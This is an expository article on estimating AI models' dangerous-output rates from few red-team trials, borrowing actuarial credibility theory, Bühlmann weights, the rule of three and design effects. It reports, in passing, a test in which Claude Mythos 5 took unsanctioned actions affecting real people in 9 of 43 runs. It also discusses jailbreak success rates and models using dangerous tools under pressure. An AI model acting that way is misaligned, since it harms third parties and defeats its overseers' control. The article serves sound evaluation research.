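# Credibility-weighted estimates of dangerous-output rates from few red-team trials

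## The problem of estimating a dangerous-output rate from few trials

Red teaming means attacking an AI model to learn whether a hostile user could get something dangerous out of it, such as working help with a cyberattack. It started mainly as a way to find vulnerabilities. Testers now often also report an attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that succeed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes this move from qualitative to quantitative use.

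Insurance actuaries developed credibility theory to decide how much weight to give one customer's claims record when it is short, and how much to give the average of similar customers. A red-team tester who can run only a few trials faces much the same decision.

Suppose a tester can run only 20 trials on a new model. Each trial is one attempt to get a dangerous output, scored as a success if the attacker gets one and a failure otherwise. All 20 fail. The tester also has results for four older models, each attacked 200 times in the same way. In this invented example, those attacks succeeded 4, 10, 16 and 18 times, which gives rates of 2%, 5%, 8% and 9%. The tester now has to estimate the new model's dangerous-output rate.

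The tester wants to know the dangerous-output rate, which is the probability that a trial of a stated kind succeeds against the new model. The tester can only estimate it, using the attack success rate, which is 0 out of 20 here. The four older models form the pool, and their average, 6%, is the pooled rate. Some of them may belong to one model family, a group of models from a single developer that share a lineage, such as successive versions or sizes. Shrinkage moves the new model's estimate part of the way toward the pooled rate.

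### What a tester can conclude from 0 of 20

A run of 20 red-team trials with no dangerous output is weaker evidence of a low rate than it seems. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of such a run is (1 − p)^20. That is 82% at a true rate of 1%, 36% at 5%, and 12% at 10%.

To get an upper limit, the tester looks for the rate at which a clean run would be just 5% likely:

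(1 − p)^20 = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/20) = 0.861

p = 0.139

That is the one-sided 95% upper bound, 13.9%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run of 20 would turn up less than one time in 20. (This is a statement about how often such runs occur. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this model's rate lies below 13.9%. For that the tester would need some view of which rates were plausible beforehand, and the other models are one place to get it.)

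A shortcut comes from taking logarithms, which for n trials gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n, a result statisticians call the "rule of three". *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to AI safety tests. Doctors had adopted it long before. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for samples above 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular adverse event in their own patients. With 20 trials the rule gives 15%, which is slightly too high, and it always errs in that cautious direction.

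| Trials, all failures | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |

The upper bound on the rate falls only in inverse proportion to the number of trials. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 trials with no dangerous output, and Kaur puts the number for 0.1% at just under 3,000.

The four older models all have rates below 13.9%. The worst of them, at 9%, would go 20 trials without a success about 15% of the time. The tester can fairly rule out a disastrous rate such as 30%, since a model with that rate would go 20 trials without a success less than once in a thousand times. But the tester can't tell from these trials alone whether the new model is safer than any of its predecessors.

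### Three ways to use the other models' results

The tester can ignore the results from other developers' models, which keeps them from influencing the estimate. The estimate for the new model is then 0%, perhaps reported with the 13.9% upper bound. But nobody believes the 0%, and the bound is a poor substitute for an estimate. A tester who used 13.9% in a comparison would rank the new model as more dangerous than one that gave way 18 times in 200, even though all 20 attempts on the new model failed. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues more generally that people use upper bounds to be conservative, but that this can backfire when the bounds are used in a later prediction or decision. It advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative", which means basing the estimate on all the available information, including what was known before the data came in.

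At the other extreme, the tester can give every model the pooled rate of 6%. This is sensible if the models barely differ, because the estimate is then based on 800 trials instead of 20. But it is a bad idea if they differ a lot, partly because a developer who builds a much safer model gets no credit for it.

Or the tester can mix the two:

estimate = Z × (own rate) + (1 − Z) × (pooled rate)

Z is a weight between 0 and 1. If Z is 0.2, the new model's estimate is 0.2 × 0% + 0.8 × 6% = 4.8%.

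That looks prudent, because the pool has raised a suspiciously low rate. But the same arithmetic can also lower a high one. If the new model had produced dangerous output in 3 of 20 trials, its own rate would be 15% and the mixed estimate 7.8%. The tester would have cut an alarming figure roughly in half because other models did better. Whether that reduction is justified depends on how the one-fifth weight was chosen and whether the other models are relevant to this one.

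### Why the number of trials stays small

When prompts are short and scoring is automatic, the right solution is to run more trials. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and if none of them produced a dangerous output, the upper bound on the dangerous-output rate would fall to 0.57%.

Estimating a dangerous-output rate from trials works much less well when the attacker is a human expert who adapts to the model's responses. Kaur argues that an expert who issues a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last, has run only one trial. A second trial requires starting over with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first. By that count, a week of skilled work might add only one or two trials.

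Agentic tests, in which the model works through a long task by itself, are expensive in a different way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, runs them on simulated company networks, one of which takes 32 steps to compromise. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports ten attempts per model on a network, with a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on the 32-step network and 3 of 10 on a second one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 on the first. These runs measure capability, not whether a model can be talked out of a refusal, but having few trials creates the same uncertainty. An exact 95% interval is 26% to 88% for 6 of 10 and 7% to 65% for 3 of 10, so these counts alone are not enough to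 say with confidence which model is better at the task.

Running more trials by making each one shorter doesn't solve this problem. AISI found that a larger token budget meaningfully raised its estimates of what models could do, so evaluations with a small budget will understate their capabilities.

A more recent count concerns behaviour rather than skill. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test of Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. That is a rate of 21%, with an exact interval from 10% to 36%. The upper bound is more than three times the lower, even after 43 long runs and for an event that turned out to be common.

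Strictly speaking, n also goes back to zero with each new checkpoint (a saved version of the model). The Mythos Preview result came from a newer checkpoint than the one AISI had tested before, and the newer one did better. Most testers would still give the old results some weight, which is already an informal kind of pooling.

### How actuaries met the same problem

Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, a standard text for trainee actuaries, describe the insurance version of this problem. The average driver in some population has 0.2 accidents a year, but one driver picked at random has had three in five years, or 0.6 a year. The insurer's best estimate of this driver's future accident rate is probably below 0.6, because even good drivers have unlucky years, and probably above 0.2, because this driver may be a bad one.

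American actuaries faced this problem in workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees injured at work. They first asked how much data is enough. In 1914 Mowbray, in *How Extensive a Payroll Exposure Is Necessary to Give a Dependable Pure Premium?*, called a rate dependable if it had a high probability of lying close to the true one. In his example, the observed count had to have a 90% chance of falling within 10% of the expected count. For temporary injuries, which hit about 5.5% of workers in a year, an insurer needed to observe 4,605 workers. For fatal accidents, at 0.06%, it needed 448,264. The calculation depends only on the probability of the event, so a tester facing a dangerous-output rate of 5.5% would need 4,605 trials to meet the same standard.

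This grew into what actuaries call limited fluctuation credibility. A record above some threshold gets full weight, and a shorter one gets partial weight, commonly the square root of the fraction of the threshold it reaches. Mahler and Dean give 1,082 expected claims as a threshold in common use. At a pooled rate of 6%, reaching that threshold would take about 18,000 trials, so 20 trials would get a weight of around 3%. The new model's estimate would be 5.8%, barely below the pooled rate.

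The rule doesn't account for how much the customers differ. A machine shop's short record deserves no weight if all shops are equally dangerous, but a lot if they vary enormously. *An Examination of Credibility Concepts* (Philbrick, 1981) criticizes a well-known exposition of the subject for the same omission, because it said that credibility depends on the value of prior knowledge and then set a threshold from the observations alone.

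Whitney had already recognized this in *The Theory of Experience Rating* in 1918. In his example, an insurer could charge a machine shop the average rate for machine shops or a rate based on the shop's own accidents. He argued that the balance between the two depends on the size of the shop's record, how hazardous the work is, how closely the shops' true hazards cluster around their average, and how reliable that average is. He derived, with simplifications, a weight for the shop's own record of the form Pn/(Pn + K), where Pn is the number of accidents expected in a shop of that size at the class rate. He had no data for K, and measuring the spread of true hazards in every class was impractical, so K "must be determined by judgment".

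Whitney also noted that the method has little to offer for fires, which are so rare that one building's record has almost no value as evidence. The insurer has to treat the building as a typical member of its class. The rarest and worst AI outputs resemble fires much more than sprained wrists, so a mixed estimate from 20 trials will be the pooled rate with a slight adjustment, whatever the formula. Whitney left catastrophes out of the theory, and Mowbray gave a similar warning about coal mining and blasting.

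The modern form came from the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann. By the 1960s, American insurers had used credibility weights for decades, with good results but a weak theoretical justification. In *Experience Rating and Credibility* (1967), Bühlmann found the straight-line function of a customer's observed average that estimates the customer's true average with the smallest expected squared error. It gives the observed average a weight of n/(n + K), where K is the average variance within a customer's record divided by the variance of the true averages between customers. These two quantities are now called the expected value of the process variance and the variance of the hypothetical means, as OpenActTexts' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* explains. Bühlmann needed no assumption about the shape of either distribution.

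Philbrick illustrates why these two quantities matter with four marksmen, each aiming at a different spot on a target. One of them, you don't know which, fires a single shot, and you have to guess where his next one will land. If all four shoot tightly, or their aiming points are far apart, you can infer a great deal from that one hole about who fired it. If their shots scatter widely around neighbouring points, you'd do better to guess near the middle of the target.

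For the invented counts above, K is a little under 80 trials, which gives the weight of one fifth. This weight is much larger than the 3% from the limited fluctuation rule because the four older models do seem to differ. Estimating K from data requires estimating Bühlmann's two variances, and he remarked that the problem of doing so directly from observations had "not yet been attacked".

### From machine shops to AI models

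As of December 2026, no published work appears to apply Bühlmann's formula to red-team success rates. The nearest uses are in insurance for AI products. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) builds on an extension of the formula to price liability for self-driving cars, and checks its predictions by leaving out one city at a time. *Insuring Every Action* (2026), on insuring AI agents, uses Bühlmann only as an analogy. The closest practice in model evaluation is the hierarchical model, which treats each system's rate as a draw from a distribution estimated from the data. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application* takes a related approach, borrowed from exam scoring, and treats adversarial prompts as hard test questions.

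The mathematics is old, but its application to dangerous-output rates is mostly untried, so a tester with 20 clean trials faces two questions. The first is whether the split between variation within models and variation between them justifies adjusting this one model's estimated rate. The second is whether Bühlmann's weight suits a decision about one model, since it minimises squared error on average over many customers from one portfolio. An insurer with thousands of machine shops cares about that average, but the tester has to sign off on a single model.

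Pooling across model families can fail when a new model can't be treated as another draw from the same class. An insurer can usually treat a new machine shop this way. It is harder to do so with a new AI model, because its developer has probably studied how the last one failed and may have trained the new one against the same attacks, while another developer may have done neither.

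## Defining the rate so that results from different models can be pooled

The invented example assumed that the tester had attacked all four older models in the same way, which is rarely true of real results. One developer may have tried 50 cybercrime prompts once each and counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, while another hired experts for a week and had people read every output. Both would report a percentage, but the two percentages measure different things, so there is no good reason to pull a new model's estimate toward their average.

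A dangerous-output rate depends on the test conditions as well as the model. These conditions include the prompts, the effort put into eliciting a dangerous output, the judge (the person or program that labels each output) and the rule for what counts as a success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* formalizes this by defining the rate in terms of a true criterion of success, a distribution of attack goals and the conditions of the attack. A test covers only a sample of those goals with its prompts and uses a judge as a stand-in for the true criterion.

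### Capability, propensity and safeguard failure

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a model's capabilities as what it would usually succeed at if it tried, and its propensities as its behavioural tendencies. A model may be able to guide someone through making a bioweapon and still decline to do it. AISI's network attacks measured capability, while Anthropic's count of unsanctioned actions by Claude Mythos 5 measured propensity. A safeguard failure happens when a user asks for dangerous help and the system gives it, although the developer meant it to refuse. Most attack success rates measure safeguard failures.

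Each of these calls for a different test. A tester measuring capability should push the model as hard as possible, because a failed attempt may only reflect poor prompting. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to the abilities of likely misusers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the code treats propensities as a separate source of risk.

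A model's propensity depends on the situation the tester puts it in. In *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of whether models would use dangerous tools if they had them, OpenAI's o3 had a rate of 2.2% under standard conditions. Pressure raised the rates of such low-scoring models to as much as 59.3%. *PropensityBench* also found that general capability had little to do with propensity, so a tester can't use capability to estimate propensity.

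A safeguard failure rate describes the whole product, including any filters outside the model, so two products built on the same model can have quite different rates.

### One try or the best of many

*Comparison requires valid measurement* gives two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Measurement validity means that each observed rate is a sound measurement of its own probability. In the paper's analogy, a drug trial can't meaningfully compare three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one, even with more patients. An average of those two survival rates would also be meaningless, so pooling needs both conditions too.

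The commonest failure of coherence is in the number of tries. Suppose that each try at a prompt has a 2% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in 20 tries is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^20 = 1 − 0.668 = 33%

The model is the same in both cases, so a tester who pooled the 33% with single-try rates would make its rate of dangerous outputs look about 17 times as high as it is.

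*Comparison requires valid measurement* discusses a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an established one. The 31% allowed one response per prompt, but the 89% came from picking the most promising of 392. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per response would produce at least one success in 392 about 98% of the time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) reversed the ranking of two attack methods on one target model by changing the number and arrangement of tries. The method that had led by 32 percentage points then trailed by 50.

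The formula above converts between single-try and best-of-20 rates correctly only if every prompt has the same chance of success. When that chance is 2%, the best-of-20 rate is 33%. But if one prompt in 50 always succeeds and the rest never do, the average single-try rate is still 2% and the best-of-20 rate is also 2%. Any other mix of prompts with the same average gives a best-of-20 rate between 2% and 33%.

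Real prompts differ in this way. *Comparison requires valid measurement* reports that when Llama 2 was run under 49 sampling settings, the single-try rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is). The best-of-49 rate still rose with temperature, because more prompts moved from almost no chance of success to a small one. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, also found that failure rates varied a lot between prompts, and that models that looked alike after three or fewer samples per prompt turned out to differ with more sampling. The tester therefore needs the record of every try to pool a best-of-20 result with single-try results.

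### How far the judge can move the rate

An imperfect judge misses some successes and raises some false alarms. If the true rate is α, the expected attack success rate is

(share of successes caught) × α + (share of failures wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

*Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly, but their expected scores are 60% and 46%. On the first system, the judge correctly flags 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 30% of the failures. On the second, those rates are 76% and 16%. So even a judge with the same overall accuracy on every model can make equally safe models look different.

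Safety testers usually deal with much lower rates, where false alarms matter more. At a true rate of 2%, a judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures as successes will report a rate of 6.7% on average, and nearly three quarters of the reported successes will be false.

Automated judges, which are usually language models themselves, are more accurate on some tested models than on others. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports 6,642 human labels for outputs from four open-weight models. Judges' accuracy varied with the model, the attack and the type of harm, and was often close to chance. The sample was hard because it consisted of outputs that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. Still, people agreed with that flag in only 1,437 cases.

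Scoring the same outputs with different judges isolates the judge's effect on the reported rate. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Scanners Lie* with Garak, a widely used program that automatically attacks a model and scores the results. They compared Garak's built-in scoring with a language-model judge on 25 categories of attack. The two disagreed on more than 5% of outputs in 22 categories, and on more than half in six. Reported rates could move by up to 33% in either direction depending on the judge.

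Nguyen and colleagues report the most extreme gap. For one type of attack, keyword matching counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), while a language model with a detailed scoring guide counted 4 (2.7%). Many replies contained no refusal phrase but didn't answer the request.

The prompts can also make a measurement invalid. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examined the ten prompts behind a reported success rate of over 80% for political activities that OpenAI's policy prohibited. Answering one of them would clearly have violated the policy, but seven were borderline and two were harmless.

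Of all these faults, differences in judging are the easiest to fix afterwards. Testers can't increase the effort that went into an old attack, but if they have the older models' saved outputs, they can score them all again with one judge and have people check a sample from each model.

### Scaffolds and software settings

Developers often deploy a model inside a scaffold, software that feeds it tasks and combines its outputs. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 outcomes. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the scaffold only 0.5%. Two of the scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than a point.

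The average effect of scaffolds hides large differences between models. A "map-reduce" scaffold, which splits a task into pieces for separate calls to the model, lowered the overall score by 7.3 points. On a benchmark of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), its average effect was close to zero, but on the same questions Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower with the scaffold and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. The scaffold's effect also varied strongly between benchmarks.

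This interaction makes pooling harder than a large average effect would. If a scaffold lowered every model's result by seven points, the tester could add seven points back. No single correction works when the scaffold raises some models' results and lowers others'.

Gringras measured bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and excessive refusal, so its effect sizes may not carry over to dangerous outputs. Part of the map-reduce effect came from the test, because the scaffold removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions before most of the calls. Changing the format from multiple-choice to open-ended alone moved some scores by 5 to 20 points.

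Even the software that runs a test can change the score. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran one model on nominally the same benchmarks through three common evaluation packages. Its scores differed by about 22 points on two of the benchmarks because the packages were scoring subtly different things under the same name.

### Harm domain against model identity

Combining results on different kinds of harm could also be very misleading. In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) gave five open-weight models 20 scenarios in each of seven domains, running each scenario three times, and measured how often the models provided real help with the harm. The average rate ranged from 14.7% for human trafficking to 85.7% for the design of surveillance systems.

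| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Harm domain | 35.6% |
| Scenario within a domain | 26.3% |
| Particular combinations of model and scenario | 23.5% |
| Model | 14.6% |

The domain of harm explained more than twice as much of the variation in compliance as the model did. Across all seven domains, Llama 3.3 complied 16% of the time and Mistral Nemo 57%. But Llama would seem the more dangerous model if we compared only its rate on surveillance requests, 52%, with Mistral's rate on trafficking requests, 27%.

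These shares should be treated as rough. Bugaud chose the domains to differ, which raises the domain share, and a different five models would give a different model share. The main judge was also one of the five models. Bugaud repeated the test on five closed models through a deployed coding product and found much lower compliance rates. Four of the five never helped in any of the four domains with the strongest criminal laws. Scientific fraud and surveillance again drew the most compliance.

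Rates should therefore go into the same pool only if they share a harm domain and a protocol, meaning the same prompts, level of effort, number of tries, judge and success rule. A shared domain is not enough, because compliance can vary widely within it. In Bugaud's study, compliance ranged from 0% on one labour-abuse sub-topic to 84% on another.

Being this strict leaves less data to pool. A tester with 200 trials per model spread over seven domains has fewer than 30 for each, and some older models will drop out of the pool. The other domains are also informative, since Bugaud's models kept roughly the same order across domains (an average rank correlation of 0.68). Adding up the counts can't use that information, but a hierarchical model could by giving each domain its own average.

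### Repeated tries at one prompt

Even under a single protocol, 100 tries may not be worth 100 trials. If a model refuses a certain prompt nine times, it will probably refuse it the tenth time too, so the tenth try adds little. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household. In 1965 Leslie Kish gave the name "design effect" to the factor by which a sampling design raises the variance of an estimate, compared with a simple random sample of the same size. For equal groups of m tries, it is

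design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between prompts. It is 0 if tries at the same prompt are no more alike than tries at different prompts, and 1 if every try at a prompt gives the same result.

Suppose a tester runs 10 trials on each of 10 prompts, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 100 trials are equivalent to 100 / 3.7, or about 27, effective trials. The standard error is 1.9 times what it would be if all 100 trials were independent.

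| Design of 100 trials | Design effect (ρ = 0.3) | Effective trials |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, 1 try each | 1.0 | 100 |
| 50 prompts, 2 tries each | 1.3 | 77 |
| 20 prompts, 5 tries each | 2.2 | 45 |
| 10 prompts, 10 tries each | 3.7 | 27 |

More tries at the same ten prompts add little information. With 1,000 tries at each, the 10,000 results would be equivalent to only 33 independent trials, and no number of further tries could raise that above 10/ρ. Asking a judge to score the same output repeatedly is limited in the same way. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item by a language model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

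The right value of ρ depends heavily on the grouping. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found a ρ of about 0.74 for maths problems that share a template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. For coding tasks from the same software repository, ρ was only about 0.04.

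In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), differences between pairs of models on a general knowledge test had a median correlation of just 0.001 between questions on the same subject. Because the average subject had 859 questions, even this small correlation gives a design effect of almost 1.9.

None of those are red-team prompts, but Bugaud's data come closer, with three tries for each pair of model and scenario. Intervals that accounted for this grouping were about 1.4 times as wide as naive ones, which implies a design effect near 2 and a ρ of roughly 0.5. The ρ of 0.3 assumed in the worked case is therefore not excessive.

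Different prompts can also be near-copies, especially if someone wrote them as variations on a known weakness. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) grouped adversarial prompts by similarity of meaning and found that standard methods overstate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

If the 20 clean trials on the new model were five tries at each of four prompts, and ρ is 0.3, they carry about as much information as nine independent trials, and the 95% upper bound rises from 13.9% to roughly 28%. The tester can't estimate ρ from these trials, because 20 identical outcomes have no variance, so the estimate has to come from the older models. Qiu's results suggest that this can work, since ten earlier systems were enough to predict how much clustering would widen the spread of scores for a typical new one, though individual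 systems varied.

### The prompts in the test and the prompts outside it

Whether clustering matters depends on what the tester wants to generalize to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The two estimates can be equal and still need different error bars, because only the error bars for generalized accuracy have to allow for which questions happened to be in the test.

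The same goes for a dangerous-output rate. With 10 tries at each of 10 prompts, an average rate of 6% and ρ at 0.3, as before, the estimate has a standard error of about 2.0 percentage points for the rate on those ten prompts and about 4.6 points for the rate on all prompts of that kind. Extra tries at the same prompts shrink the first error toward zero, but most of the second comes from having only ten prompts.

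NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The statistical models it recommends also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks. On one, they were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. On the other, they were less consistent on each question, but their performance varied less between questions.

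A red-team tester nearly always wants the generalized rate, since attackers won't limit themselves to the tester's list. But its larger error bar is only right if the prompts resemble a random sample of the wider universe of prompts. Red-team prompts are often ones that worked on an earlier model, and no standard-error formula corrects for that selection.

### How these faults distort the variance split

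The credibility weight depends on separating random variation within models (EVPV) from variation in true rates between them (VHM). Treating clustered trials as independent makes the random variation look too small. The rates of the four older models, 2%, 5%, 8% and 9%, have a standard deviation of 3.2 points. With 200 independent trials per model, chance would account for about 1.7 points, and the remaining variation would look like real differences. But if each model faced its own set of 20 prompts, ten times each, with ρ at 0.3, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 3.2 points, and the results would give no reason to think that the models differ.

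A tester who missed this would count variation from the choice of prompts as VHM and give the new model's own trials too much weight. Using the same 20 prompts for every model removes much of the problem, because an easy prompt raises all the rates together. It doesn't remove the variation from different models failing on different prompts, which in Bugaud's data was nearly as large as the variation between scenarios. The new model's own trials need the same correction. If its 20 trials carry only as much information as nine independent ones and nothing else changes, their weight falls from about a fifth to about a tenth.

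Differing protocols usually inflate VHM directly. If four models all have a true rate of 4%, a perfect judge might score two of them, while the other two get a judge that catches every success but also flags 5% of failures. The expected rates are then 4%, 4%, 8.8% and 8.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, almost as large as in the tester's pool. The difference between the judges causes all of this spread, and running more trials would only make the false difference between the models look more certain.

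Mismatched protocols can also hide a real difference between models, for instance if the most dangerous model faced the weakest attack. If one judge makes the same false alarms on every model, the spread between models barely changes, so the variance split does not reveal the error. The pooled rate is then too high, and so is every estimate that the tester pulls toward it.

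## Deriving the credibility weight from the two variances

A tester who has measured every model in the pool under one protocol still has to choose how far to move the new model's estimate toward the pooled rate. To decide, the tester splits the variance of a single trial into EVPV, the part within models, and VHM, the part between them. Dean (2005), in *Topics in Credibility Theory*, gives a short derivation for trainee actuaries that shows what the result implies, and doesn't imply, about one model.

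### What the derivation assumes

The derivation treats each model's true rate p as a random draw from a distribution that all the models share. The pooled rate estimates the mean of that distribution, μ. Given a model's p, its trials are independent, and each succeeds with probability p.

The true rates can differ between models by any amount, but each model's own rate must stay constant while the tester measures it. Bühlmann called this homogeneity in time. Dean describes it as "a major assumption that is easily violated in practice", because a young driver, for example, improves with experience. In red teaming, the assumption fails if the developer updates a filter partway through the trials or if the attackers improve as they go.

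The assumption of a shared distribution is harder to defend for AI models, and a tester can only partly check it against data. The rest of the derivation is based on this assumption.

### Splitting the variance of one trial

Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. For a model with true rate p, a trial has mean p and variance p(1 − p). Now suppose the tester picks a model at random from the pool and runs one trial on it. The outcome depends on which model came up and on luck, and its variance is the sum of a part for each:

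variance of one trial = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p) = EVPV + VHM

E means the average over the models in the pool. For yes/no outcomes the sum is very simple. EVPV is μ − E[p²], and VHM is E[p²] − μ². Adding them cancels E[p²] and leaves

EVPV + VHM = μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ)

The pooled rate therefore fixes the total variance, but not how it divides within and between models. If every model has the same rate, all the variance is within models. If some models always produce dangerous output and the rest never do, all the variance is between models, and the tester can identify which kind a model is from a single trial.

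Real pools are much closer to the first case. If the observed rates of the four older models (2%, 5%, 8% and 9%) were their true rates, the average of p(1 − p) would be 0.05565 and the variance of the four rates would be 0.00075. These add up to 0.0564, which is 0.06 × 0.94, the total variance of a single trial. Almost 99% of that variance would be due to luck, even though the worst model would produce dangerous outputs more than four times as often as the best.

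The between-model share of the variance is an intraclass correlation, like ρ for repeated tries at one prompt, except that the groups are models instead of prompts.

### Finding the weight

The tester has n trials on the new model and an own rate, x. The estimate will be a straight-line function of it, a + bx, and the aim is to choose a and b so that the expected squared error E[(a + bx − p)²] is as small as possible. The trick is to separate luck from real differences between models:

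a + bx − p = b(x − p) + [a − (1 − b)p]

The first piece is luck, since x − p is the gap between the model's observed and true rates. The piece in square brackets depends only on which model it is. When the tester squares the sum and averages, the cross term vanishes, because x is right on average for any given model. The variance of x around p is p(1 − p)/n, which averages EVPV/n over the pool. That leaves

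b² × EVPV/n + E[(a − (1 − b)p)²]

Only the second term contains a, and it is smallest when a = (1 − b)μ. The expected squared error is then

b² × EVPV/n + (1 − b)² × VHM

A large b exposes the estimate to luck in the model's few trials. A small b ignores real differences between this model and the rest. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero balances the two:

b × EVPV/n = (1 − b) × VHM

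b = VHM / (VHM + EVPV/n) = n / (n + K), where K = EVPV/VHM

This b is the credibility weight Z, and the estimate is Z × (own rate) + (1 − Z) × μ.

Dean also gives a shorter derivation. The tester can estimate p by the observed rate, which has an expected squared error of EVPV/n, or by μ, which has an expected squared error of VHM. Weighting each estimate in proportion to the reciprocal of its expected squared error again gives the observed rate a weight of n/(n + K).

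The assumption that trials are independent affects only the term EVPV/n. Bühlmann remarked that without this assumption, some other function of n replaces that term. When trials are clustered by prompt, the tester can replace n with the effective number of trials. With ten prompts and a ρ of 0.3, that number can't exceed 33. In the invented pool, where K is a little under 80, the new model's own record could then never get a weight above about 0.3.

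Dean notes that the weight is optimal only if the tester knows the true EVPV and VHM. In practice, testers have to estimate both. Grenander published formulas for this in 1957, as Philipson pointed out in *Comments on Different Deductions of Expressions for Conditional Expectations*.

### What the pool is worth in trials

K has a concrete meaning, which is easier to see if the estimate is written with counts:

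estimate = (successes + K × μ) / (n + K)

This is the rate the tester would get by adding K imaginary trials, with successes at the pooled rate, to the real ones. K is also the number of real trials at which the model's own rate becomes as accurate as the pooled rate μ. After K trials, the expected squared error of the model's own rate is EVPV/K, which equals VHM, the expected squared error of μ. With fewer than K trials, a tester who had to choose between the two rates would do better on average to report the pooled rate.

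K doesn't depend on how much data is in the pool. More trials on older models give more precise estimates of μ and the two variances, but they don't make the new model more similar to the older ones. If the older models differ greatly from one another, their average might count for only as much as ten trials on a new model, even if it comes from 10,000 trials.

Putting Z back into the error formula gives the size of the gain:

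expected squared error = Z × EVPV/n = EVPV/(n + K)

Pooling multiplies the mean squared error by Z, from EVPV/n to Z × EVPV/n. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) gives the same product for normally distributed data. Since Z = n/(n + K), the product equals EVPV/(n + K), so the mixed estimate is as accurate, on average, as an estimate from n + K trials on the new model alone.

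For the invented pool, the mixed estimate from 20 trials is as accurate as the model's own rate would be from nearly 100. The typical error, taken as the square root of the expected squared error, falls from 5.3 percentage points for the own rate to 2.4 for the mixed estimate. The pooled rate alone has a typical error of 2.7 points, so adding the new model's 20 trials reduces the error by only 0.3 points, and the mixed estimate depends very little on the new model's own results.

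### When the rates follow a Beta distribution

A Bayesian would start from a full distribution of plausible rates and update it with the trial results. The usual choice for a probability is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). After s successes in n trials, a Beta(α, β) distribution becomes Beta(α + s, β + n − s), whose mean is

(α + s) / (α + β + n)

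That is the credibility estimate with K = α + β. The two variances give the same K, because for a Beta distribution VHM is μ(1 − μ)/(α + β + 1) and EVPV is α + β times as large. Actuaries call such a match "exact credibility", and OpenActTexts lists several other pairs of distributions for which it holds.

For example, if rates across models follow a Beta(0.5, 9.5) distribution, the mean rate is 5%, but the distribution is very lopsided. Half the models have a rate below 2.4%, while about 4% have a rate above 20%. EVPV is 0.0432 and VHM is 0.0043, so K is 10, and with 20 trials Z is 20/30, or two thirds.

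| Successes in 20 trials | Own rate | Mixed estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 5% | 5.0% |
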